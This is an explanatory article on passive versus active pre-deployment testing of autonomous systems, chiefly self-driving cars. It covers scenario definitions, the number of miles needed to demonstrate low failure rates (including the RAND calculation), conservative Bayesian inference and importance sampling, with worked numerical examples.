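# Active and Passive Testing of Autonomous Decision-Making Systems Before Deployment

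## What is passive testing, and what is active testing?

An autonomous system makes decisions that a person would otherwise make. A self-driving car decides when to brake, a warehouse robot decides how to grip a box, and a software agent decides which files to change. Before such a system goes into use, its developers need to know how often it will decide badly and in what circumstances. In passive testing, they run the system in ordinary conditions and record how its decisions turn out. In active testing, they work out which situations would reveal the most about the system and test it in those. The choice matters because serious failures are rare in a mature system. Passive testing may take a very long time to reveal them, while active testing may turn up failures that almost never happen in use.

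### The basic terms, through one example

Take a self-driving car on a highway. A slower vehicle moves into its lane a short way ahead, and the car has to brake.

The system under test is whatever makes the car's decisions, and testers usually treat it as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses that term for a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A driving program built from large neural networks qualifies even if the tester has all of its code.

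A scenario is a situation the system faces, described by its starting conditions and by what everyone else then does. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, distinguishes functional, logical and concrete scenarios by their level of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower vehicle cuts in on a highway." A logical scenario specifies the quantities that matter, such as the gap between the vehicles and how fast it is closing, and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and it is the only kind that can be run.

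The operational distribution describes how often each scenario comes up in real use. For example, cut-ins with a gap of forty meters are common, while those with a gap of four meters are rare. Car researchers call this the naturalistic distribution and estimate it from recordings of ordinary driving. Estimating it is harder in other fields. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study of military systems, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) expect the relevant distributions to be unknown for autonomous systems even when no enemy is trying to disrupt them.

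A failure is an outcome that breaks a stated requirement, here that the car must not hit the other vehicle. Suppose the other vehicle holds its speed, the car's software takes half a second to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 8 meters per second every second. These numbers are invented but reasonable. A car closing at v meters per second needs a gap of v/2 + v²/16 meters to avoid a crash, which is 11.25 meters at a closing speed of 10 meters per second and about 4.1 meters at 5.

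The wording of the requirement matters because some tests make a crash unavoidable. At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, a car with no reaction delay would need 6.25 meters to stop, so braking could not prevent a crash if a tester placed a vehicle five meters ahead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call the resulting verdict a false rejection, and they argue that most methods built around critical scenarios produce such impossible tests. A tester should exclude that crash when judging the software but include it when estimating how many people will get hurt.

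The failure rate is the probability of failure per trial, or per mile, under the operational distribution. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it does not, then the failure rate per trial is the sum of p(x) × F(x) over all scenarios. The rate depends on both the system and its surroundings, so the same software has a different failure rate in a city where drivers cut in more closely.

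### Passive testing

Passive testing uses scenarios that arise as they would in use or are drawn at random, regardless of what the tester hopes to learn. Passive testing of a self-driving car takes several forms.

The most familiar form of passive testing is driving on public roads with a person at the wheel who can take over. Li and colleagues call this generic testing. Its great advantage is that nobody has to model the operational distribution, because the road supplies it, at least for those roads, in that season, at those hours. Its drawbacks are that informative events are rare and the public shares the risk. Sparrow and colleagues discuss the Uber test vehicle that struck and killed a pedestrian at night in 2018, when the safety driver on board could not prevent the collision.

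In a less dangerous arrangement, a human drives while the software receives the same sensor data and decides what it would do, but has no control. Engineers often call this shadow mode. roboticlab.eu's *Testing Infrastructure* describes a similar method at Tesla, which uses its existing fleet as a large distributed test bed. The scenario is whatever the driver drove, and the driver's corrective action is the criterion of correctness. Every scenario is realistic because it comes from actual driving, but the method compares decisions and mostly cannot observe their outcomes. If the software would have braked half a second later than the human did, nobody can tell from the recording alone whether it would have crashed, because its car would have been in a different place from that moment on and the traffic around it might have reacted differently. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened.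 A nervous driver is also a poor standard, because software that was right to carry on is marked wrong whenever the driver brakes needlessly.

The last form takes place in a simulator. The tester draws a gap and a closing speed at random, runs the cut-in, notes whether the car crashed, and repeats. If the draws follow the operational distribution, the fraction of runs that end in a crash estimates the failure rate. The general method is to put the agent in a naturalistic environment, observe what it does, and compute statistics on a large number of results. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as widely adopted.

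Of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 45 explored scenarios with fixed parameters of this sort, and only nine of those used realistic distributions. The others treated all values in the range as equally likely. Uniform sampling is just as passive, but the fraction of its tests that end in a crash is not a failure rate, because it produces two-meter gaps as often as forty-meter ones.

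### Active testing, and where the line falls

A test is active if the tester chooses scenarios for what they are expected to reveal. An active test is also adaptive if those choices depend on how the system did in earlier scenarios.

| Test of the cut-in | Chosen for what it may reveal? | Depends on earlier results? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving on public roads | No | No | Passive |
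| Random draws in a simulator | No | No | Passive |
| Evenly spaced sweep of gaps and speeds | No | No | Passive |
| Fixed suite of hard cut-ins | Yes | No | Active |
| Search that moves toward near-crashes | Yes | Yes | Active and adaptive |

Parameter sweeps and combinatorial suites could arguably be called either passive or active. A tester who sweeps the gap from 2 to 60 meters in steps of two has picked the scenarios, but hasn't picked any particular gap because they expect trouble there. A combinatorial suite tries every combination of values for, for example, any three parameters at least once. Zhang and colleagues group both methods with random sampling as "naive search". No run in these methods influences the next, so a tester can run them all in parallel. Their other category, "guided search", uses the results of each round to decide where to search next.

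Molin, Aguilar and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving*, adopt this division and call the two kinds of testing passive and active. They distinguish them only by feedback, so a fixed suite of hard scenarios would also count as passive. There is a case for this, but it hides the influence of earlier results. People build such suites from crash reports, expert judgment and the failures of earlier systems, though not from the results of the system being tested. It also hides the fact that a system's score on scenarios picked for their difficulty has no simple relation to its failure rate in use, which matters more to anyone reading the score than whether the suite was adaptive.

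Fixing the choice of scenarios in advance also has a drawback. Testers often generate a library of scenarios from a surrogate model, which predicts the system's performance with little computation. Yang and colleagues point out that these libraries frequently work badly when the system differs from the surrogate. A cut-in that a cautious driving program fails to handle may be easy for an aggressive one, and vice versa.

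Molin and colleagues also ran the comparison, on a simple automatic emergency brake in a simulator. One car follows another on a highway, the leading car brakes abruptly, and a monitor checks whether the follower brakes adequately once it is closer than a computed safe distance. The tests varied the follower's speed and the distance at which its emergency brake triggers. The passive method chose these values with a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly over the range without using any results. In 70 runs it found 2 violations. The active method began with a few random runs and fitted a surrogate to the outcomes. It then picked each new run with an acquisition function, a formula that weighed the surrogate's prediction of trouble against distance from the points already tried. It found 11 violations, and its runs clustered at high speeds and short trigger distances.

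This is a small demonstration with only two parameters, and any engineer could have guessed which corner of their range was dangerous. Neither method controlled the values of more than 25 other quantities, including weather. The 2 in 70 is a crude estimate of how much of the tested range is dangerous, but the 11 in 70 doesn't estimate anything, because the method that produced it was designed to make that number large.

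Many practical methods combine passive and active testing. Yang and colleagues propose one that draws a scenario from the naturalistic distribution and, with a fixed probability, runs it unchanged. Otherwise, it keeps drawing until the surrogate predicts a chance of failure above some threshold, then runs that scenario. When many trials can be run, the method periodically retrains the surrogate on the results so far. The passive trials can still reveal kinds of failure that the surrogate does not predict.

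An active test can also end up working almost like a passive one. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) assumes that most scenarios have a criticality of exactly zero. A search that only tries to raise criticality then has no gradient to follow, and it degrades into random sampling. For the cut-in, scoring only whether the vehicles crashed causes this problem, because a fifty-meter gap and a thirty-meter gap both score zero. Scoring each run by how close the two vehicles came gives the search a direction.

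### Simulation is a separate choice

Active testing happens mostly in simulators, but a simulator can also be run passively, as with the random draws above. A tester can also work actively with a real car, by having a second driver cut in on a closed track at whatever gap looks most informative. Li and colleagues rank the settings by how much control they give the tester, with public roads giving the least, closed courses more, and simulation the most. Control makes active testing possible, but a tester who has it can still test passively.

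A simulator makes each trial cheaper and safer, while a good choice of scenarios reduces the number of trials. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers modeling and simulation in one section, and adversarial testing and automated search for outliers and boundaries in others. It recommends simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against treating it as a replacement. It also notes that some decision-making software runs properly only in real time, so a simulator cannot run through years of driving overnight.

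### The other meaning of passive testing

Software and telecommunications engineers use "passive" and "active" for a different distinction. In their usage, a passive tester checks a system's behavior against a specification by watching it run or reading its recorded traces, without sending it any inputs. An active tester supplies inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

Brzeziński (2011), in *Active – Passive*, traces interest in passive testing of this kind to the early 1980s and describes a long dispute over whether it counts as testing. In the mainstream view, a tester by definition stimulates and controls the system. Researchers who work on passive testing have often avoided the argument by calling their tools observers, trace checkers or monitors. Brzeziński thinks the mainstream view is a convention with no deeper justification, and also sees a practical advantage in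 passive testing. Active testing takes place in finite sessions, and its results are only useful later if the system stays the same, but real systems keep changing.

A test can be active in one sense and passive in the other. If a simulator draws a cut-in at random, a telecommunications engineer would call the test active because the cut-in is artificial, but it is passive in the other sense because the tester did not choose the cut-in. Shadow mode is passive in both senses. From here on, "active" and "passive" refer only to how the scenarios come about.

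### Three goals, and why they call for different scenarios

A good choice of scenarios depends on the tester's goal, and Corso and colleagues distinguish three. In falsification, the tester looks for any scenario in which the system breaks the requirement. In most-likely failure analysis, the tester looks for the failing scenario with the highest p(x). In failure probability estimation, the tester estimates the failure rate, which is the sum of p(x) × F(x) over all scenarios.

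Return to the car that needs a gap of v/2 + v²/16 meters, and suppose for simplicity that only these cut-ins ever defeat it:

| Gap | Closing speed | Gap needed | Frequency in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 15 m/s | 21.6 m | 0.1 per million cut-ins |
| 4 m | 5 m/s | 4.1 m | 4 per million |
| 11 m | 10 m/s | 11.25 m | 3 per million |

Any row is enough for falsification, but a search will tend to find the top one. Searches of this sort typically minimize the closest distance between the vehicles, which is smallest in the most extreme situation. Here that is also the rarest failure, and one that no braking could have avoided. Two practitioners interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) remarked that search can turn up critical scenarios that are unrealistic or extremely improbable. Such a search is still useful early in development,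 when the software has gross faults and an engineer wants any reproducible crash as quickly as possible. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 papers on testing end-to-end driving systems, in which learned software handles everything from sensing to steering, and found that all 16 were mainly about generating critical scenarios.

The most likely failure is the four-meter cut-in, where the car falls a few centimeters short of avoiding a crash. To find it, the search must stop rewarding severity once it has found a crash. Corso and colleagues give a cost function that does this. It scores safe scenarios by how safe they are and assigns failures a cost of −p(x), where p(x) is the scenario's likelihood, so minimizing the cost favors the more common failures. The search therefore ends at the border between passing and failing, at the point where real traffic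 comes closest to crossing it.

Neither answer gives the failure rate, which is 7.1 per million. A tester who knew only the most likely failure would put it at 4 per million, and one who knew only the extreme failure would put it at 0.1. Estimating the rate requires covering all the ways of failing, roughly in proportion to how often each occurs, and keeping track of p(x) throughout. An article from the Stanford AI Lab recommends importance sampling for this, which draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling. It assigns optimization and related searches to the other two goals. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits one surrogate model step by step and uses it for all three goals. But even a long list of crashes from a pure falsification search cannot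 be turned into a rate if nobody recorded how probable the scenarios were or which ones the search passed over.

Passive testing aims naturally at the rate. Each trial is a fair draw, and counting the failures is all the arithmetic it needs.

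## Why do rare failures make passive testing so slow?

Passive testing estimates a failure rate by counting failures, so it needs enough trials to observe some, or to rule out luck as the reason there were none. The number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. An hour or two of watching will reveal that a warehouse robot drops one box in a hundred. But if a car kills someone once in a hundred million miles, its developers may replace the whole test fleet before they have driven enough miles to estimate the rate well.

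### Showing that a rate is low

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can reason backwards from this. If the failure rate were p or higher, a clean run of that length would be very unlikely, so the tester rejects such rates. To do this at confidence C, the chance of a clean run has to be at most 1 − C:

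(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of one in a million or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of having a rate below one in a million. That probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

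Three million trials is also a minimum. A system that fails once in two million trials has half the allowed failure rate, but it would get through three million trials without a failure only 22% of the time. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to make the same claim. Passing the test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, so after three million trials without a failure, the tester still can't distinguish a system that fails once in ten million trials from one that fails once in ten billion.

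Independence is also a strong assumption, because a thousand trips down the same stretch of highway are not a thousand separate tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked out what an assessor can claim when the trials may be correlated, and found that assuming independence is only sometimes cautious.

### Measuring a rate

Often a ceiling isn't enough, and the tester wants to know the rate itself. The natural estimate is x/n, the number of failures divided by the number of trials. When failures are rare and independent, their count varies from one test to the next with a standard deviation of about √x, so a 95% confidence interval runs from x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x. The relative half-width is 1.96√x divided by x, or 1.96/√x. Setting it equal to the precision the tester wants, δ, gives

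x = (1.96/δ)²

Estimating the failure rate to within 20% takes 96 observed failures. Getting to within 10% takes 384, and to within 5% takes about 1,500.

The failure rate does not appear in this formula, so a tester needs about 96 failures however rare they are. The rate only determines how many trials it takes to observe them. At one failure per million trials, 96 failures take about 96 million trials, 32 times as many as the clean run above.

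### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the policy research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in 2013. They asked three questions about how far self-driving cars would have to drive before their death rate could be compared with that figure.

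They first asked how many miles the cars would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving around the clock every day of the year at an average of 25 miles per hour.

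They also calculated that estimating such a death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. A regulator seems very unlikely to approve a test that requires so many deaths.

The last question was how many miles would show that the cars were safer than human drivers. This depends on how much safer they really are, and Kalra and Paddock assumed a death rate 20% lower. It also depends on which mistakes the tester is willing to risk. They allowed a 5% chance of declaring the cars safer when they were not. They also asked for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it was real. With H for the human rate and λ for the cars' rate, the number of miles is

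n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. The answer is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Without the requirement on power it falls to 5 billion, but then the test has an even chance of missing the improvement.

Kalra and Paddock considered even these numbers optimistic, because they had treated the human fatality rate as a known constant, when it is an estimate and had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. The rate rose after their report and then fell, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives 1.10 for 2025. That is almost the same as the 2013 figure, so the calculation hardly needs updating.

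The assumed fleet size is easier to challenge. On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied on the same list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock had asked how to justify letting a vehicle operate on a mass scale, not whether a vehicle already operating on that scale has turned out to be safe. He compared this to certifying an airliner. Most large airliners have had low accident rates, but the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

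Strigini's answer seems right for testing before deployment, since a developer with 100,000 cars on the road has already deployed. Waymo's driverless cars passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But they were already operating without a driver when they covered that distance, and it's still less than the smallest number of miles Kalra and Paddock give for deaths.

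### Better systems and newer versions

Both basic formulas have p in the denominator, so halving the failure rate doubles the testing needed to measure it. Comparing the rate with a fixed benchmark is different, because a large difference takes less testing to detect than a small one. If the cars had half the human death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give about 1.1 billion miles instead of 11 billion, though the approximation behind it becomes rough with only six deaths expected. If their death rate were 5% below the human rate, the formula would give 215 billion miles. Passive testing can therefore show that cars are much safer than human drivers long before it can measure how much safer, and it's nearly useless for checking whether this year's software is slightly safer than last year's.

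Debugging slows down for the same reason. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analyzed failures from the testing of a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. By the fortieth failure, total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures get fixed early, leaving faults that each cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

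Fixing a fault also changes the system, but the formulas assume that every trial tested the same system. If a developer releases new software after 200 million failure-free miles, those miles tested only the old software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that testing supports a claim about reliability only if it used the same version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to become confident in the repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. No developer will leave driving software unchanged for the 12.5 years that the RAND fleet would need, so under the strict rule the mile count would keep returning to zero.

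### The curse of rarity

Rare failures are a problem for the system's own learning as well as for its testers. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean the combination of rare safety-critical events and the great many variables involved in the situations that produce them.

The second difficulty is the curse of dimensionality. If each of ten variables can take ten values, there are ten billion possible combinations. Deep learning handles many variables fairly well when it has plenty of relevant data, and statisticians have good methods for rare events when there are few variables. In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and Feng argue that driving involves both rare events and many variables, and that each problem gets in the way of the usual solution to the other.

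Rare failures give a learning algorithm little to learn from. A neural network is trained on batches of examples. For each example, the training program calculates how a small change in the network's parameters would improve the result, then averages these changes across the batch into one adjustment, called the gradient. Suppose that only one example in a million comes from a moment when a crash was possible, and that each batch has a thousand examples. Then about 999 batches in a thousand contain no such moment. The ordinary examples still change the parameters. Their effects on crash avoidance cancel out over the long run but not within any one batch, so for that purpose most adjustments are noise. When a batch does contain a critical example, averaging it with 999 ordinary ones dilutes its effect.

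Liu and Feng prove a version of this. Let ρ be the fraction of examples that are safety-critical. They compare the usual estimate of the gradient with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. Both are correct on average, but the variance of the usual estimate is at least 1/ρ times as large. If one example in a million is critical, it is at least a million times as large. The proof assumes that the contributions of ordinary examples average exactly zero and that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical. Liu and Feng say that the first assumption needs to hold only approximately, and that the second is most plausible early in training.

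The paper describes the variance as growing "exponentially with the rarity", where rarity is the number of zeros in 1/ρ. The variance therefore grows only in proportion to 1/ρ, just as the number of trials grows with 1/p in the formulas for testing.

As a result, each improvement from safety training reduces the supply of the examples that made it possible. A car that has a near-crash every 10,000 miles provides ten times as many examples per mile as a car that has one every 100,000. The 2022 paper argues that the network needs both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing, since it has to learn which action separates the two outcomes. Liu and Feng's remedy, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains only on the safety-critical moments.

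### What testers know before the test

The formulas for testing assume no prior knowledge of the system. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer with no prior beliefs who has seen a system run for some time without failing should expect an even chance that it will run for the same time again. To expect a billion hours of operation before the next failure, roughly the standard for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

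Strigini defends the conclusion of the RAND calculation but objects that it treats the car as if nothing were known about its safety beforehand. Developers take many precautions before a car drives in traffic, and an assessor who knows about them has reason to think the car fairly safe before the first mile. The sensible question is then how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Bayesian inference is the standard way to estimate a failure rate from test results. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which says how probable each possible failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for the death rate of a new car. When the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends largely on the details of the prior, so an assessor who chooses a prior for mathematical convenience may be making up much of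 the answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior from the assessor. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate that no real vehicle could beat, because tires burst and engines fail. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method calculates the lowest confidence that any of them gives in the claim the assessor wants to make.

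When the test has produced no failures, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p, the bound that the assessor hopes to establish. In other words, the good car is only as good as promised, the bad car is only barely too bad, and the two are as hard as possible to tell apart by driving. After n clean miles, the odds that the car meets the bound are approximately

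θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the RAND question. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as they are. The odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, which takes 69 million miles without a death instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts 10% sure needs 476 million. By the same formula, one who starts with even odds needs about 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure. For a failure rate of one in a million, an assessor who is 90% sure that the true rate is a hundred times lower needs about 750,000 trials without a failure instead of 3 million.

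Prior confidence can therefore save three quarters of the driving, but the remaining 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. The rest comes from whatever justified the 90%. No amount of failure-free driving will support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor never gave any reason to believe one. Salako and Zhao add that when tests may be correlated, even a good record will eventually reduce the confidence of an assessor who starts with too little.

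Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simulation and from verifying safety subsystems simple enough to check by conventional means, such as a monitor that stops the car. They would set the starting value from history, by asking what fraction of similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that history usually provides little confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight. Each success has to be a system that achieved an extremely low failure rate, which only long operation can establish, and the new project has to resemble the old ones. It's doubtful that anyone has such a record for cars driven by neural networks.

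Under this method, a failure during the test greatly increases the number of miles required. With the same 90% belief, supporting the claim of at most 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles would take about 190 million miles without a death. With one death, Zhao and colleagues estimate that it would take 3.9 billion miles. The increase is so large because the assessor's belief allows for the possibility that a car which meets its goal is nearly perfect. A death would be almost impossible in such a car, so one that happens counts heavily against the belief that the car meets its goal.

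The type of failure also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that intervenes when it detects danger. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They show that if the log records that the monitor failed but not how, even deliberately cautious use of the data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

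Conservative Bayesian inference also relaxes the strict rule about new versions. Suppose the old software has driven the 69 million clean miles, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues find that the new version needs no miles of its own if the assessor is certain of this, 19 million at 99% confidence, and about 170 million at 80%. The last figure is larger than the old version's 69 million because the assessor has no direct belief about the new version, only an uncertain comparison with the old one.

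A change of surroundings also reduces how much earlier testing counts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that has driven through the winter without failing and now has to drive in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and past a certain point more winter driving adds almost nothing.

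An assessor can also estimate the chance of completing a limited amount of further operation without a mishap, rather than a failure rate, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) do in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Their method starts with the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault. To be 95% confident that the system will drive as far again as it already has without a mishap, the assessor must have started out 82% sure that it has no such fault. For five times the distance, the assessor must have been 92% sure, and for a hundred times, 95%. The past record therefore adds useful confidence over a short horizon, but over a long one the assessor is again relying on the prior. Bishop and colleagues think the approach suits small fleets in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, better than cars sold to millions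 of people.

### What passive testing can measure

Passive testing can still be practical for common failures. The table applies the two basic formulas to events with very different frequencies. The car figures are from Kalra and Paddock, and the rate for the robot is invented.

| Event | Rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Trials to measure within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drops a box | 1 in 100 picks | 300 picks | 9,600 picks |
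| Reported car crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 125 million miles |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion miles |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 96 billion hours |

A robot that makes a pick every ten seconds would finish its 9,600 picks in a little over a day. Passive testing can also be practical for slow-moving vehicles in restricted places. Zhao and colleagues find that fewer than a thousand miles without a failure are enough for an industrial or agricultural vehicle that must fail less than once in a thousand miles, if the assessor is already 90% sure that it fails at most once in ten thousand miles.

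A determined company could drive enough miles to test a system's rate of reported crashes. The RAND fleet would need about a month of crash-free driving to show that it matches the human rate, and three years to show a 20% improvement. Soon after the report appeared, Bishop (2016) argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, another mailing-list message, that crashes were perhaps the right thing to count anyway. Seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and cars will still have them when software drives. By his reading of the RAND graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to answer the question.

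Later results support him on feasibility. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with injuries. Differences this large can be detected in relatively few miles. At the national crash rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives roughly 5 million miles for a 55% reduction. A later analysis of 56.7 million miles broke the results down into eleven types of crash.

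It is less clear whether a low crash rate implies a low death rate. Bishop's argument works if the same fraction of crashes are fatal whether a person or software is driving. But alcohol is involved in about 41% of fatal crashes in Kalra and Paddock's figures. Software can't be drunk, so its fatal crashes will have other causes. Those causes may seldom produce minor crashes first, in which case counting minor crashes would give little warning of fatal ones.

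## How can deliberately chosen tests give a true failure rate?

A passive tester must wait for ordinary conditions to produce the roughly 96 failures needed to measure a rate to within 20%. Importance sampling produces them sooner by running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in use. The system will therefore fail far more often in testing than in use, but a tester who knows how much more often each scenario was run can correct for this exactly.

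### The derivation

The failure rate r is the average of F(x), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, under the operational distribution p(x):

r = Σ p(x) × F(x)

Now suppose that the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, the proposal, which gives scenario x the probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

r = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

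The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the scenario's weight, w(x). The failure rate equals the average of w(x) × F(x) under the proposal. To estimate it, the tester draws n scenarios from the proposal, runs them, adds up the weights of those in which the system failed, and divides by n. If a scenario comes up ten times as often in the test as in use, each failure in it counts as a tenth of a failure.

This estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives some probability to every failing scenario that can occur in use, because each test then contributes r on average. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) states this condition for automated vehicles. (This is a different Zhao from the one who worked on conservative Bayesian inference.) If q(x) is zero for one of these failing scenarios, its term drops out of the sum, and the estimate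 will be too low on average however many tests the tester runs. The proposal can leave out safe scenarios without biasing the estimate.

An unbiased estimate can still vary widely from one test to the next. The variance of a single test's contribution is

Σ q(x) × w(x)² × F(x) − r²

and the number of tests needed for a relative half-width of δ at 95% confidence is

n = (1.96/δ)² × [Σ q(x) × w(x)² × F(x) / r² − 1]

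If the proposal is the operational distribution, every weight is 1 and the sum is r. For a small r, the formula then gives about 96/r tests for a half-width of 20%, the same number as passive testing requires. A different proposal needs fewer tests only if it makes the sum of squared weights smaller.

### A worked example

Suppose 1 in 10,000 scenarios in real use is hard, and the system fails in 1% of the hard scenarios and none of the others. The overall failure rate is then 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Passive testing would take about 96 million tests to measure this rate to within 20%.

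The tester now draws hard scenarios half the time. Each hard scenario has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and a test fails with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The average contribution of a test is 0.005 × 0.0002, which equals the true failure rate of one in a million. The average squared contribution is 0.005 × 0.0002², or 2 in 10 billion. Dividing this by the square of that rate gives 200, so the tester needs 96 × 199 tests, or about 19,000. That is about 5,000 times fewer than before.

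| Share of tests on hard scenarios | Weight of each failure | Tests that fail | Tests to measure within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (passive) | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 96 million |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 1 in 200 | 19,000 |
| 100% | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 9,500 |

In every row, the tester sees about 96 failures. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests it takes to see them, but here it doesn't reduce the number of failures needed. The last row, which looks best, relies entirely on the assumption that ordinary scenarios never cause a failure, because the tester never runs one.

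The figure of 96 failures applies only when all the failures have the same weight, as they do in this example. When the weights differ, the number of failures needed is roughly 96 times the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight, with both averages taken over the failures. If one failure in a hundred has 100 times the weight of the others, the tester needs about 2,400 failures, because the estimate depends mostly on how many of the heavy ones the tester happens to sample. A good proposal therefore has to produce many failures and give them similar weights.

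These figures assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true when failures are few. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for any finite number of tests, and it cites Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities as ways to get such bounds with weighted samples. For the example above, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest possible weight, would require 1.8 million tests. Bennett's inequality, which also uses the variance, would require about 39,000, roughly twice as many as the normal approximation. To use it, the tester must know both the variance and the largest weight a failure can have.

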